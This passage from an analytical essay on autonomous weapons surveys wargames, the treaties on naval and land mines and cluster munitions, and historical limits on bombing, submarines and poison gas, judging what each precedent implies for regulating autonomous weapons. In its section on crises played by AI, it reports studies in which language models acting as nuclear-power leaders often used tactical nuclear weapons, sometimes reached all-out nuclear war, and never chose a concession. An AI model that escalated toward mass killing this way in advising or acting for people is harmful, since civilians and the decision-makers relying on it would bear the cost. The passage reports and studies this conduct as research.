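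4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

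The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths in the wargame made it "a different game". Wong thought the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The research team also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation.

The moves suggest that misunderstanding and the perceived low risk of attacking unmanned craft mattered at least as much as speed. The AI's blockade confused its opponents, and China may have seen unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk targets. But the United States and Japan made an ordinary human decision to sink the submarine, after judging China's behaviour unacceptable. A rule requiring human approval for each attack might not have prevented any of this.

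The game offers some support for the idea that competition forces states to delegate decisions to machines. The United States and Japan mostly let people decide and put machines rather than people at risk, which RAND considers the least escalatory arrangement. China did roughly the reverse and held the initiative for most of the game, while the more cautious side kept having to react. Players also used their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so a state might delegate more than it wants to look determined.

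All this comes from a single game, and other players might have produced a different outcome. Such a game can reveal a danger that planners had missed, but not how likely it is. The same limit applies to a Hoover Institution wargame from autumn 2025 that Keating (2026) describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Keating played a senior Chinese general. In the scenario, an AI-enabled weapon killed American soldiers on a ship, bringing the two countries to the brink of war. The organisers had scripted the weapon's malfunction, so the game tested how people respond to an accident.

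### Crises played by AI

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the move was accidental.

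The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a simulated accident after it had already picked an extreme action. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

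GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still relevant to crisis instability, because a player that expects to lose at a fixed time has little reason to wait.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result from Payne's. Its AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border dispute, writing their own moves and setting their own aims. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and can't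 say whether the free choice of moves or the lack of assigned goals explains the difference from Payne's games. But their result makes it risky to treat Payne's percentages as a fixed property of the models.

Repeating a wargame also does not remove a bias that the model has in every game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. The software seemed to be reproducing history instead of reasoning about the situation.

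Comparing language models with people is a better check. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Random assignment can also help. In early 2023 the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI, as described in its *Algorithmic Stability*. Comparing such groups can show whether that knowledge changes people's choices, which a single game cannot.

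League and Dawson propose running one wargame scenario a few hundred times with one model, changing only the form of the moves and the source of the goals. This could show why AI players escalate in wargames, but not whether a president or general using the same software would follow its advice.

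## Treaties on mines and other weapons that trigger themselves

Treaties on mines are the closest precedents for limits on autonomous weapons, because a mine attacks without an operator's decision at the time. Unlike models and wargames, which suggest how states might behave, these treaties show what states have accepted. The oldest, from 1907, covers naval mines.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Mines laid secretly in enemy cruising grounds sank three battleships. *Naval mining and naval mines* (Bagby, 1925) adds that the war's first mine casualties were two Russian ships that hit Russia's own hastily laid mines. The Russians then put off mining the entrance to Port Arthur until they obtained controlled mines, which an observer on shore fires through a cable.

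Bagby, a US naval officer, describes several ways to use controlled mines. An observer could track a ship and fire the mine when the ship was over it, or wait to fire until the mine signalled that a ship had touched it. Both methods put a person in the loop. The crew could also leave the circuit closed, so that any ship set off the mine, and open it only to let friendly ships pass, which is closer to having a person on the loop. Controlled mines needed cables, which restricted them to harbours and their approaches, and navies used automatic mines on the open sea.

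At the 1907 peace conference in The Hague, Britain proposed outlawing automatic contact mines in the open sea, which would have helped preserve its naval dominance, according to *Naval mines* (2017). Most other states refused to give up such an effective weapon. They settled on Hague Convention VIII, whose preamble concedes that it was "impossible to forbid" these mines. The text, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes, sets these rules:

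- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.
- Nobody may lay mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object of intercepting commercial shipping".
- Users must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow, and after the war they must remove their mines.

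Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014) explains the one-hour limit on drifting mines as a compromise that gives a fleeing warship time to escape and then protects innocent ships. A mine in a current of 1 metre per second drifts 3.6 km in an hour, but 86 km in a day. A pursuer travelling at 20 knots covers 37 km in an hour, so mines dropped in its path still have plenty of time to work. By limiting how long mines stayed dangerous, and therefore how far they could drift while dangerous, the rule kept most of the military benefit and removed most of the danger to other ships.

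### What happened in the world wars

The convention applied only if every state in a war had joined it. Russia never joined (Plotnikov, 2025, *International Law on Naval Mines*), so the convention did not strictly bind anyone in the First World War. The rule on commercial shipping was also easy to evade, because a navy could always claim a second purpose for its mines. The lawyer A. P. Higgins said the convention gave neutral ships little or no protection, according to an October 1914 newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

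The belligerents laid about 204,500 mines. Germany placed many of them near lightships and buoys, wherever warships or merchant ships might pass, and Bagby thought merchant ships probably suffered most. Drifting mines played a smaller part in fleet battles than experts had predicted. Bagby gives two reasons for this other than compliance with the one-hour rule. The North Sea was shallow enough for anchored mines, and each side feared that more mines would endanger its own ships. Germany had already mined the approaches to Wilhelmshaven so thickly that it could not use the port as an operating base.

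In 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines, which explode when a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around them. The wording of the 1907 convention did not cover them because they were not contact mines. Levie (1972) concludes in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed that the 1907 controls were insufficient. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, judges that the rules were hard to enforce and had little effect on how mines developed.

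The convention has influenced legal opinion more than it influenced those campaigns. Plotnikov argues that its underlying principles now bind all states and extend to magnetic and acoustic mines. They might even cover a sea drone that waits off an enemy coast and uses software to recognise warships. If so, the state that put it there would have to remove it after the war. But because the convention refers to "contact" mines, lawyers needed decades of interpretation to extend it to other kinds. A treaty on autonomous weapons that named a particular technology, such as machine learning, would risk the same problem.

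The 1907 rule required torpedoes to become harmless after a miss, and anyone who had a torpedo could inspect it for compliance. In *Unexploded Torpedoes Menace to Navigation*, a wartime report in Utah Digital Newspapers, the French navy ministry accused Germany of sealing the device that should have sunk torpedoes after a miss. This was one side's claim, but it could be checked by such an inspection. After the Dutch liner Tubantia sank in March 1916, investigators traced metal in its lifeboats to a German torpedo. Germany replied that a submarine had fired that torpedo at a British warship ten days earlier and missed, which would have meant that the torpedo broke the 1907 rule. The International Commission of Inquiry's *Tubantia* (1922) rejected this explanation and found that a German submarine had torpedoed the ship.

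### Mines that switch themselves off

On land, the CCW's protocol on mines regulates how armies use them. States strengthened it in 1996 because mines were killing civilians long after wars had ended. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) requires anti-personnel mines laid by hand to destroy themselves unless they are inside an area that the army marks, fences and monitors to keep civilians out. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always destroy themselves, because nobody can fence an area that quickly.

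The technical annex sets two limits on failure:

1. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
2. No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Each mine therefore needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still be live after 120. The two figures also imply a standard for the backup. If it fails independently of the self-destruct mechanism, with probability p, then:

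0.10 × p ≤ 0.001, so p ≤ 0.01

Neither a farmer nor a clearance team can tell which ten of the 1,000 mines are live, so the team must treat every mine that remains as dangerous. That is one reason campaigners preferred a ban.

Such limits are useful because engineers can test whether mines meet them. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one mine in 1,000 fails, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. They could test the two mechanisms separately with far fewer mines, provided that the failures are independent. A battery runs down in much the same way in most places, but the rate at which a recognition program mistakes a tractor for a tank depends heavily on where it is used. Even 3,000 successful tests in a desert would therefore reveal little about the program's error rate in a village.

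The protocol also requires anti-personnel mines to give ordinary detectors a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron, and requires armies to record where they lay mines. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* notes that the government controlling an area is responsible for clearing it. A state could delay complying with some of the technical standards for up to nine years, and Belarus invoked the clause allowing this, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

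By 2025 the protocol had 107 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has joined the total ban. Despite being a party, Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine.

### A ban defined by the trigger

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Parties must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

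Under this definition, a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier fires it by wire but unlawful if a tripwire sets it off. The tripwire version is unlawful because the victim triggers it and no person decides to attack at that moment. The treaty therefore offers a precedent for regulating a function instead of a type of hardware. States adopted the ban even though a soldier can add a tripwire to a Claymore in minutes, much as a technician might change a drone's settings.

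The 1997 treaty also avoids a loophole in the 1996 protocol, which covers mines "primarily designed" to be set off by people. Under that wording, a government could have claimed that a mine with several uses was primarily something else, so the negotiators dropped "primarily". In September 2026, diplomats discussing autonomous weapons similarly declined to define those weapons by their primary function.

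Vehicle-triggered mines remain legal, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. States disagree about those with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. Armies value anti-vehicle mines more than anti-personnel mines, and leaving them out made the ban easier to accept. A limit on autonomous weapons could make the same division between attacks on people and attacks on vehicles. But while a child can't set off a mine that needs the weight of a tank, a camera that finds trucks needs only different software to find people.

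### Members, casualties and withdrawals

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), part of an annual review by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 parties had finished destroying their stockpiles. Together, parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that 163 square kilometres of land and 115,000 anti-personnel mines were cleared in 2025.

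Casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance nevertheless rose 10 percent in 2025, to at least 6,929 people killed or injured, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About 84 percent were civilians. Myanmar, which has not joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties, and Syria had 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

These totals are a poor measure of whether states comply with the treaty, because they include casualties from old mines, unexploded shells and weapons made by armed groups. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). The figure for manufactured mines was the highest since 2011. Improvised mines may be the better comparison for autonomous weapons, because armed groups can also build drones from commercial parts.

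Until recently no state had ever left the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates on which five European members filed to withdraw, and each exit took effect six months later:

| State | Filed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

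Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty the most ever from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. Lithuania had also left the separate treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025.

Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty has fallen only slightly, from 166 on 1 December 2025 to 162 after five exits and Lebanon's accession, the number given in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But the total overstates the ban's strength, because most members have little use for mines. The ban is harder to keep when members fear an invasion, and members near Russia left. Stohl, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, argued in March 2025 that leaving was highly unlikely to bring a significant military advantage. If so, fear or a wish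 to signal resolve was enough to make governments leave; otherwise, they left because they needed the weapon. Either explanation is discouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons, which have more military uses than mines do.

Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war. According to a speaker at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), campaigners accept the five withdrawals as lawful because the treaty lets a state leave if it is not at war. They reject Ukraine's suspension because the treaty prohibits mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently laid by drones. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, despite a 1992 export moratorium.

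Notice periods for withdrawal would matter less in an agreement on autonomous weapons. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and would need factories and time to replace them, so its neighbours would have warning. A state that left such an agreement could load different software onto drones it already had.

### The exemption for sensors

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter smaller bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode and then act like landmines. The M483A1, an older American artillery shell, carries 88, so a 5 percent failure rate would leave about four unexploded for every shell fired.

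The convention exempts a munition if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

GICHD, a Geneva centre for mine clearance, reprints the full treaty in its *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009). The exemption suited Germany's SMArt 155 shell and the French-Swedish BONUS, which release two submunitions each. Each submunition descends slowly while its sensors scan the ground for a vehicle. If it finds one, it fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. Otherwise it destroys itself. The gunner chooses the area but not the vehicle, so both shells are autonomous weapons under the usual definition. The treaty, which most campaigners admire,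 thus made target selection by sensors one of the grounds for permitting a weapon.

How much this exemption matters for autonomous weapons is debatable. Defenders of autonomy can fairly cite it as evidence that states have judged a weapon less harmful because it finds its own target, since the text gives avoiding indiscriminate effects over an area as a reason for the exemption. But the drafters were comparing these shells with ones that scatter dozens of unguided bombs, not with weapons that a person aims. They worried mainly about what a weapon leaves behind, and three of the governments involved owned or were buying shells that qualified.

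The exemption also sets no standard for how well the sensor must tell a military vehicle from a bus, and no limit on how long or how widely it may search. In 2008 the time and area were limited because the submunitions searched only while falling. A BONUS submunition searches about three hectares as it falls. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres covers more than 3,000 times that area and can keep looking for hours. Read literally, the five conditions could arguably cover a missile that releases nine such drones, provided that each weighs enough and can destroy itself. If negotiators copy the exemption today, they will need to add limits on search time and area.

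### Leaving the consensus forums

Both bans came from states that had given up on the CCW and its consensus rule. After the CCW's 1995–96 review of its mines protocol produced restrictions rather than a ban, Canada invited governments to Ottawa and, in October 1996, challenged them to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other states refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States.

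Norway repeated the method after CCW parties failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions. The Oslo process began in February 2007 with the support of 46 states, and the resulting treaty was signed in December 2008. Meanwhile, CCW parties worked on a weaker text. A draft in a United Nations (2010) working paper would have excluded weapons listed in an annex from its definition of a cluster munition. The effort collapsed in 2011, partly because members of the new convention did not want a second treaty to legitimise weapons they had just banned.

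Leaving let the supporters move quickly and set clear rules. Fourteen months passed between Canada's challenge and the signing, and nobody had to weaken the definition to satisfy a reluctant military power. The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of both treaties. Those states own many of the weapons and do much of the fighting or preparation for it.

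Supporters reply that a ban can influence states that never sign it, by making the weapon shameful and hard to buy. The long American moratorium on mine exports is poor evidence for this, because it began five years before the treaty. Its apparent reversal during the war in Ukraine suggests that any such influence is weak when a government wants the weapon badly enough.

The trade-off depends on why a state wants the limit. A country that gives up mines to protect its own farmers benefits even if distant powers keep theirs, but one that gives up autonomous weapons because it fears a rival's swarm gains little unless the rival does too. Proposals to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons outside the CCW therefore look more promising for rules that protect civilians than for rules meant to stop an arms race.

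### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Several of the rules translate fairly directly, though each becomes harder to apply:

| Rule for mines | Version for autonomous weapons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Become harmless after a set time | Stop searching after a set time | The owner can change the timer |
| Meet a maximum failure rate | Meet a maximum rate of wrong targets | The rate varies from place to place |
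| No triggering by people | No attacks on people without approval | New software can add people as targets |
| Mark and fence the area | Keep the weapon inside a set area | The weapon moves |
| Record and clear the mines | Keep data on each attack and recover wrecks | The user controls the data |

Time limits look the most promising because hardware can enforce them. A battery that lasts half an hour limits how long a weapon can operate and how far it can travel, and changing the software can't remove that limit. A maximum endurance for weapons that search for their own targets would extend the 1907 rule, and inspectors could estimate a weapon's endurance from the size of its battery or fuel tank. However, the limit would rule out some useful weapons, such as drones that wait for hours near enemy radars.

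Fencing off a weapon is much harder when it can move. A small drone with a range of 22 km could reach any point in an area of about 1,500 square kilometres, with a perimeter of 138 km. No army will fence an area that large, and warning the people inside would also warn the enemy. A commander can set an electronic boundary instead, but civilians can't see it and the drone may drift across it if jamming disrupts its navigation.

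Mines also leave better evidence than drones do. They often stay in place for decades, and a deminer who digs one up can see what sets it off. A drone usually destroys itself when it attacks, and even if investigators recover one intact, they may not be able to tell whether a person approved the target.

The campaign against mines also gained political support because mines kept maiming farmers and children in peacetime, when nobody could claim military necessity and doctors could count the victims. Most victims of autonomous weapons, by contrast, would die during a war, among many other casualties, and investigators would struggle to tell which deaths resulted from autonomous targeting.

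## Limits on gas, bombing, submarines and blinding lasers

Aircraft, submarines and poison gas are a harder test of restraint than anti-personnel mines, because they looked far more valuable when governments tried to limit them. Governments drew up limits on all three between 1899 and 1939. In the Second World War the major powers bombed cities and sank merchant ships without warning, but they did not use gas against one another.

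Writers often cite two older cases, one as proof that bans on useful weapons fail and the other as proof that they can succeed. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, yet within decades crossbows were common in European armies. Scharre and Lamberth doubt the popular explanation that the crossbow killed from too far away, because ordinary bows shot further. They suspect that nobles hated a weapon with which a barely trained commoner could kill a knight. But the decree gives no reason, and it names archers as well as crossbowmen, so it may not have singled out the crossbow. In the second case, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns never outlawed guns, though they are said to have given them up for 250 years out of love for the sword. They moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether or not they worked, and ordered at most a few hundred guns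 a year, while many farmers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. Japan faced no serious foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853, so its experience is of limited relevance to arms control, which is mostly about rivals.

### Air bombardment, 1899 to 1939

The 1899 peace conference in The Hague banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years. Delegates feared a weapon that could fly over the front and hit undefended cities, though they did not think its projectiles crueller than shells. The 1907 conference renewed the ban, but Germany and several other powers did not sign it. The conference also forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means".

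A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to launch 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids against Britain. Air attacks on Britain did little military damage and killed about 1,400 people, compared with some 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war. But the attacks terrified Londoners, which led some officers to expect much more from bombing. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities would quickly make a society collapse. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect on morale was 20 times the physical effect. Governments therefore thought bombing far more valuable than it turned out to be.

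Rules drafted in 1923 show how hard it was to define a limit on bombing. They allowed aircrews to bomb only military targets, and only if they could do so without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, however, crews could bomb a town if they reasonably presumed that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Pilots would have had to decide what counted as "near" and "important enough". Governments never adopted these rules. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians, and in September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to refrain from it.

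Restraint between Britain and Germany lasted about a year, and Scharre and Lamberth describe how it ended:

1. Germany bombed Warsaw at once. It argued that the 1907 rule protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in return.
2. Against Britain, Hitler was more careful and ordered his air force not to start an air war. Britain attacked German ships but held back from targets on land.
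3. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities.
4. On 24 August 1940 German crews who had lost their way at night bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and anger, with each side convinced that it was only retaliating. This explains the timing well but the outcome less well, because bombers were so inaccurate that such an accident was almost bound to happen. The Butt Report, a British review in 1941, found that only about a third of the aircraft credited with attacking a target had come within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers about 200 square kilometres, so a crew ordered to hit a rail yard was in practice bombing the town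 around it.

Britain's belief in bombing also weakened restraint. It had built long-range bombers for this kind of war, and after France fell it had few other ways to attack Germany. Fear of retaliation explains why Hitler bombed Warsaw but at first held back from bombing London. That fear stopped restraining the two sides once neither government could tell whether the other had ordered an attack or a lost crew had bombed the wrong place.

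### Why submarines could hardly obey the rules

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship, search it for forbidden cargo, and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, both agreed in London, applied the same rules to submarines. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. A submarine could skip these steps only if the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search.

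Few people foresaw how valuable submarines would become. When Russia proposed banning them in 1899, many delegates thought they would be useful only for defending coasts, and the conference rejected the ban. In 1921–22, Britain, which depended on imports by sea, proposed another ban. France and others replied that the problem was how navies used submarines, not the submarines themselves.

To comply with the rules, a submarine captain had to do roughly the following:

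1. Surface near the merchant ship. Staying out of sight was the submarine's main protection, and on the surface it was slow and easy to damage.
2. Signal the ship to stop, which told everyone on board where the submarine was.
3. Send a few men across in a boat to examine the papers and cargo, and wait for them.
4. Find a safe place for the crew. A submarine had barely enough room for its own men.
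5. Sink the ship and get away.

A submarine that surfaces to search a freighter faces risks it would avoid by firing a torpedo from under water. Suppose it surfaces 1 km from a freighter with a hidden gun. If diving takes 30 seconds and the gunners fire every six seconds, they can fire five shells before the submarine disappears, and a single hole in its hull may prevent it from diving. If the freighter is 300 metres away and turns to ram at 10 knots, it arrives in about a minute. If it radios for help, an aircraft 100 km away that flies at 250 km/h will arrive in 24 minutes, quite possibly before the search is over.

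Rescuing survivors was just as dangerous for submarines. In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 torpedoed the British liner Laconia, then surfaced, took survivors aboard and broadcast its position, promising not to attack ships that came to help. An American bomber attacked it anyway. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, then ordered his crews to stop rescuing survivors.

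Germany tried to comply at the start of both wars. In 1914 its submarines mainly attacked warships, and they gave warning the few times they stopped merchant ships. In February 1915, after Britain had in effect blockaded Germany, Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The sinking of the liner Lusitania that May killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests then led Germany to spare passenger ships, and attacks rose and fell until January 1917, when Germany dropped all restrictions, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April. In 1939 Hitler again ordered submarines to follow the law, but within weeks he allowed exceptions, which kept growing.

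Historians can blame either side for this. Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913 and told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive. But it instructed captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them, even if it had not attacked, and to ram submarines on the surface. In the Second World War, merchant ships reported submarines by radio, which made them scouts for the navy. German captains therefore had good reason to treat these ships as combatants.

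American conduct suggests that the rules would probably have failed even without the British measures. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, before any Japanese merchant ship could have resisted. Compliance was possible, though it took away much of the submarine's value. Germany held back for long periods in 1915 and 1916, more to avoid war with the United States, then a powerful neutral, than because of the law.

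The submarine rules formally remained in force. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken them, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

### Rules that allow a weapon but limit its use

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states comply better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. The bombing and submarine cases suggest several reasons. Forces that are allowed to use a weapon for one purpose already have it at the front, along with crews who know how to use it. A captain or pilot in danger decides whether to obey, rather than a government that can weigh the consequences. The enemy can't tell whether a sunken ship or a burning street is the result of a mistake or a change of policy. Each exception also makes the next one easier to defend.

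The records of complete bans and partial limits are hard to compare because states choose which weapons to ban completely. They tend to ban weapons they do not value much and regulate those they want to keep. Complete bans might therefore have a better record because the weapons mattered less, not because the rules were simpler. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked better than the rules on their use. But governments rejected a submarine ban at least twice, so it was never really an option.

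Gas offers a better test, since states had prepared to use it and many officers thought it effective.

### Poison gas, from a loophole to a protocol

The 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and it stopped applying as soon as a state that had not joined it entered the war. No army had gas shells yet, and Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The United States refused to sign. According to Zanders (2025) in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the US naval delegate thought gas might prove decisive without causing needless suffering.

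French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany soon fired irritant shells at British and then Russian troops, all with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the 1899 Hague declaration banned only projectiles. That was a fair reading of the text, but the defence was weak because Germany had already fired gas shells twice.

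Britain copied the method at Loos a few months later, and the wind blew some of the gas back over its own troops. Both sides then turned to gas shells and stopped pretending to comply. By the end of the war they had fired about 66 million of them. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. Even if shells caused all of those deaths, armies fired more than 700 shells for each one.

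At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use instead. But the same treaty also set new rules on submarines, and France refused to ratify it because of them. The wording on gas nevertheless became the core of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

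The Protocol forbids the use of gas in war but not its possession. Negotiators first tried to control trade in war gases but could not separate them from chemicals that industry needed. Small countries also objected that a trade ban would leave them unable to retaliate, while industrial countries could make as much gas as they liked. Many governments joined on condition that they could use gas against a state that used it first or had not joined. The Protocol was a contract between its parties, as Zanders explains, and in practice it amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

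### Why the major powers did not use gas in 1939–45

When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, but apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, the powers that could retaliate with gas did not use it on the battlefield.

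Historians usually give three reasons: fear of retaliation, the limited usefulness of gas, and moral disgust. Comparing the occasions when a state could have used gas helps to separate fear from usefulness:

| Attacker and target | Could the target reply with gas? | Would gas have helped? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes, against troops without masks | Used |
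| Japan against China | No | Yes | Used in small amounts |
| Germany and Britain against each other | Yes | Only a little against troops with masks | Not used |
| United States against Japanese-held islands | Hardly | Yes, against caves and tunnels | Not used |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Hardly at first | Yes | Used |

Fear of retaliation fits every case in the table except the American one, which Price and Tannenwald emphasize. American leaders could have feared that using gas in the Pacific would lead to its use in Europe, but Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended that concern, and the United States still did not use gas on Okinawa, where fighting continued until late June. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Protocol, so the law does not explain American restraint either. American planners did consider using gas in an invasion of Japan, however, so the restraint was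 not a firm refusal.

Fear of retaliation also doesn't explain why states held back from gas but not from bombing cities. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, pointed out that "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Leaders could also keep gas in central depots, whereas their bomber crews were over enemy territory every night and could start an escalation if they got lost.

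The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) that strong modern armies gave up gas because they had better weapons, and that it remained useful mainly to weaker armies in static wars. A soldier can get a mask and a protective suit for about $500, but no suit will stop a large bomb. Gas also lingers, which obstructs an army trying to advance through the area it has just attacked. Members of a cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 12 people. Devereaux doubts that morality, or even fear, would have kept Stalin from using a war-winning weapon he had in his depots when German troops were near Moscow.

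That is persuasive about mustard gas but less so about nerve agents. Germany had developed tabun and sarin without the Allies' knowledge. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) quotes an American army textbook's judgment that German attacks with them "would have been devastating". Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives more practical reasons for German restraint. Many of the latest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, early victories made them seem unnecessary, and raw materials later ran short. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation influenced at least the armed forces. Gas hampers even a protected army, because soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well.

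Richard Price, a political scientist, gives most weight to a moral taboo. He and Tannenwald accept that leaders feared retaliation, but ask why they feared gas more than firebombing. Part of their answer is that after the First World War, chemical companies and military gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and unintentionally frightened the public into demanding a ban. Legal and moral opposition then kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, so they were poorly prepared to use it in 1939.

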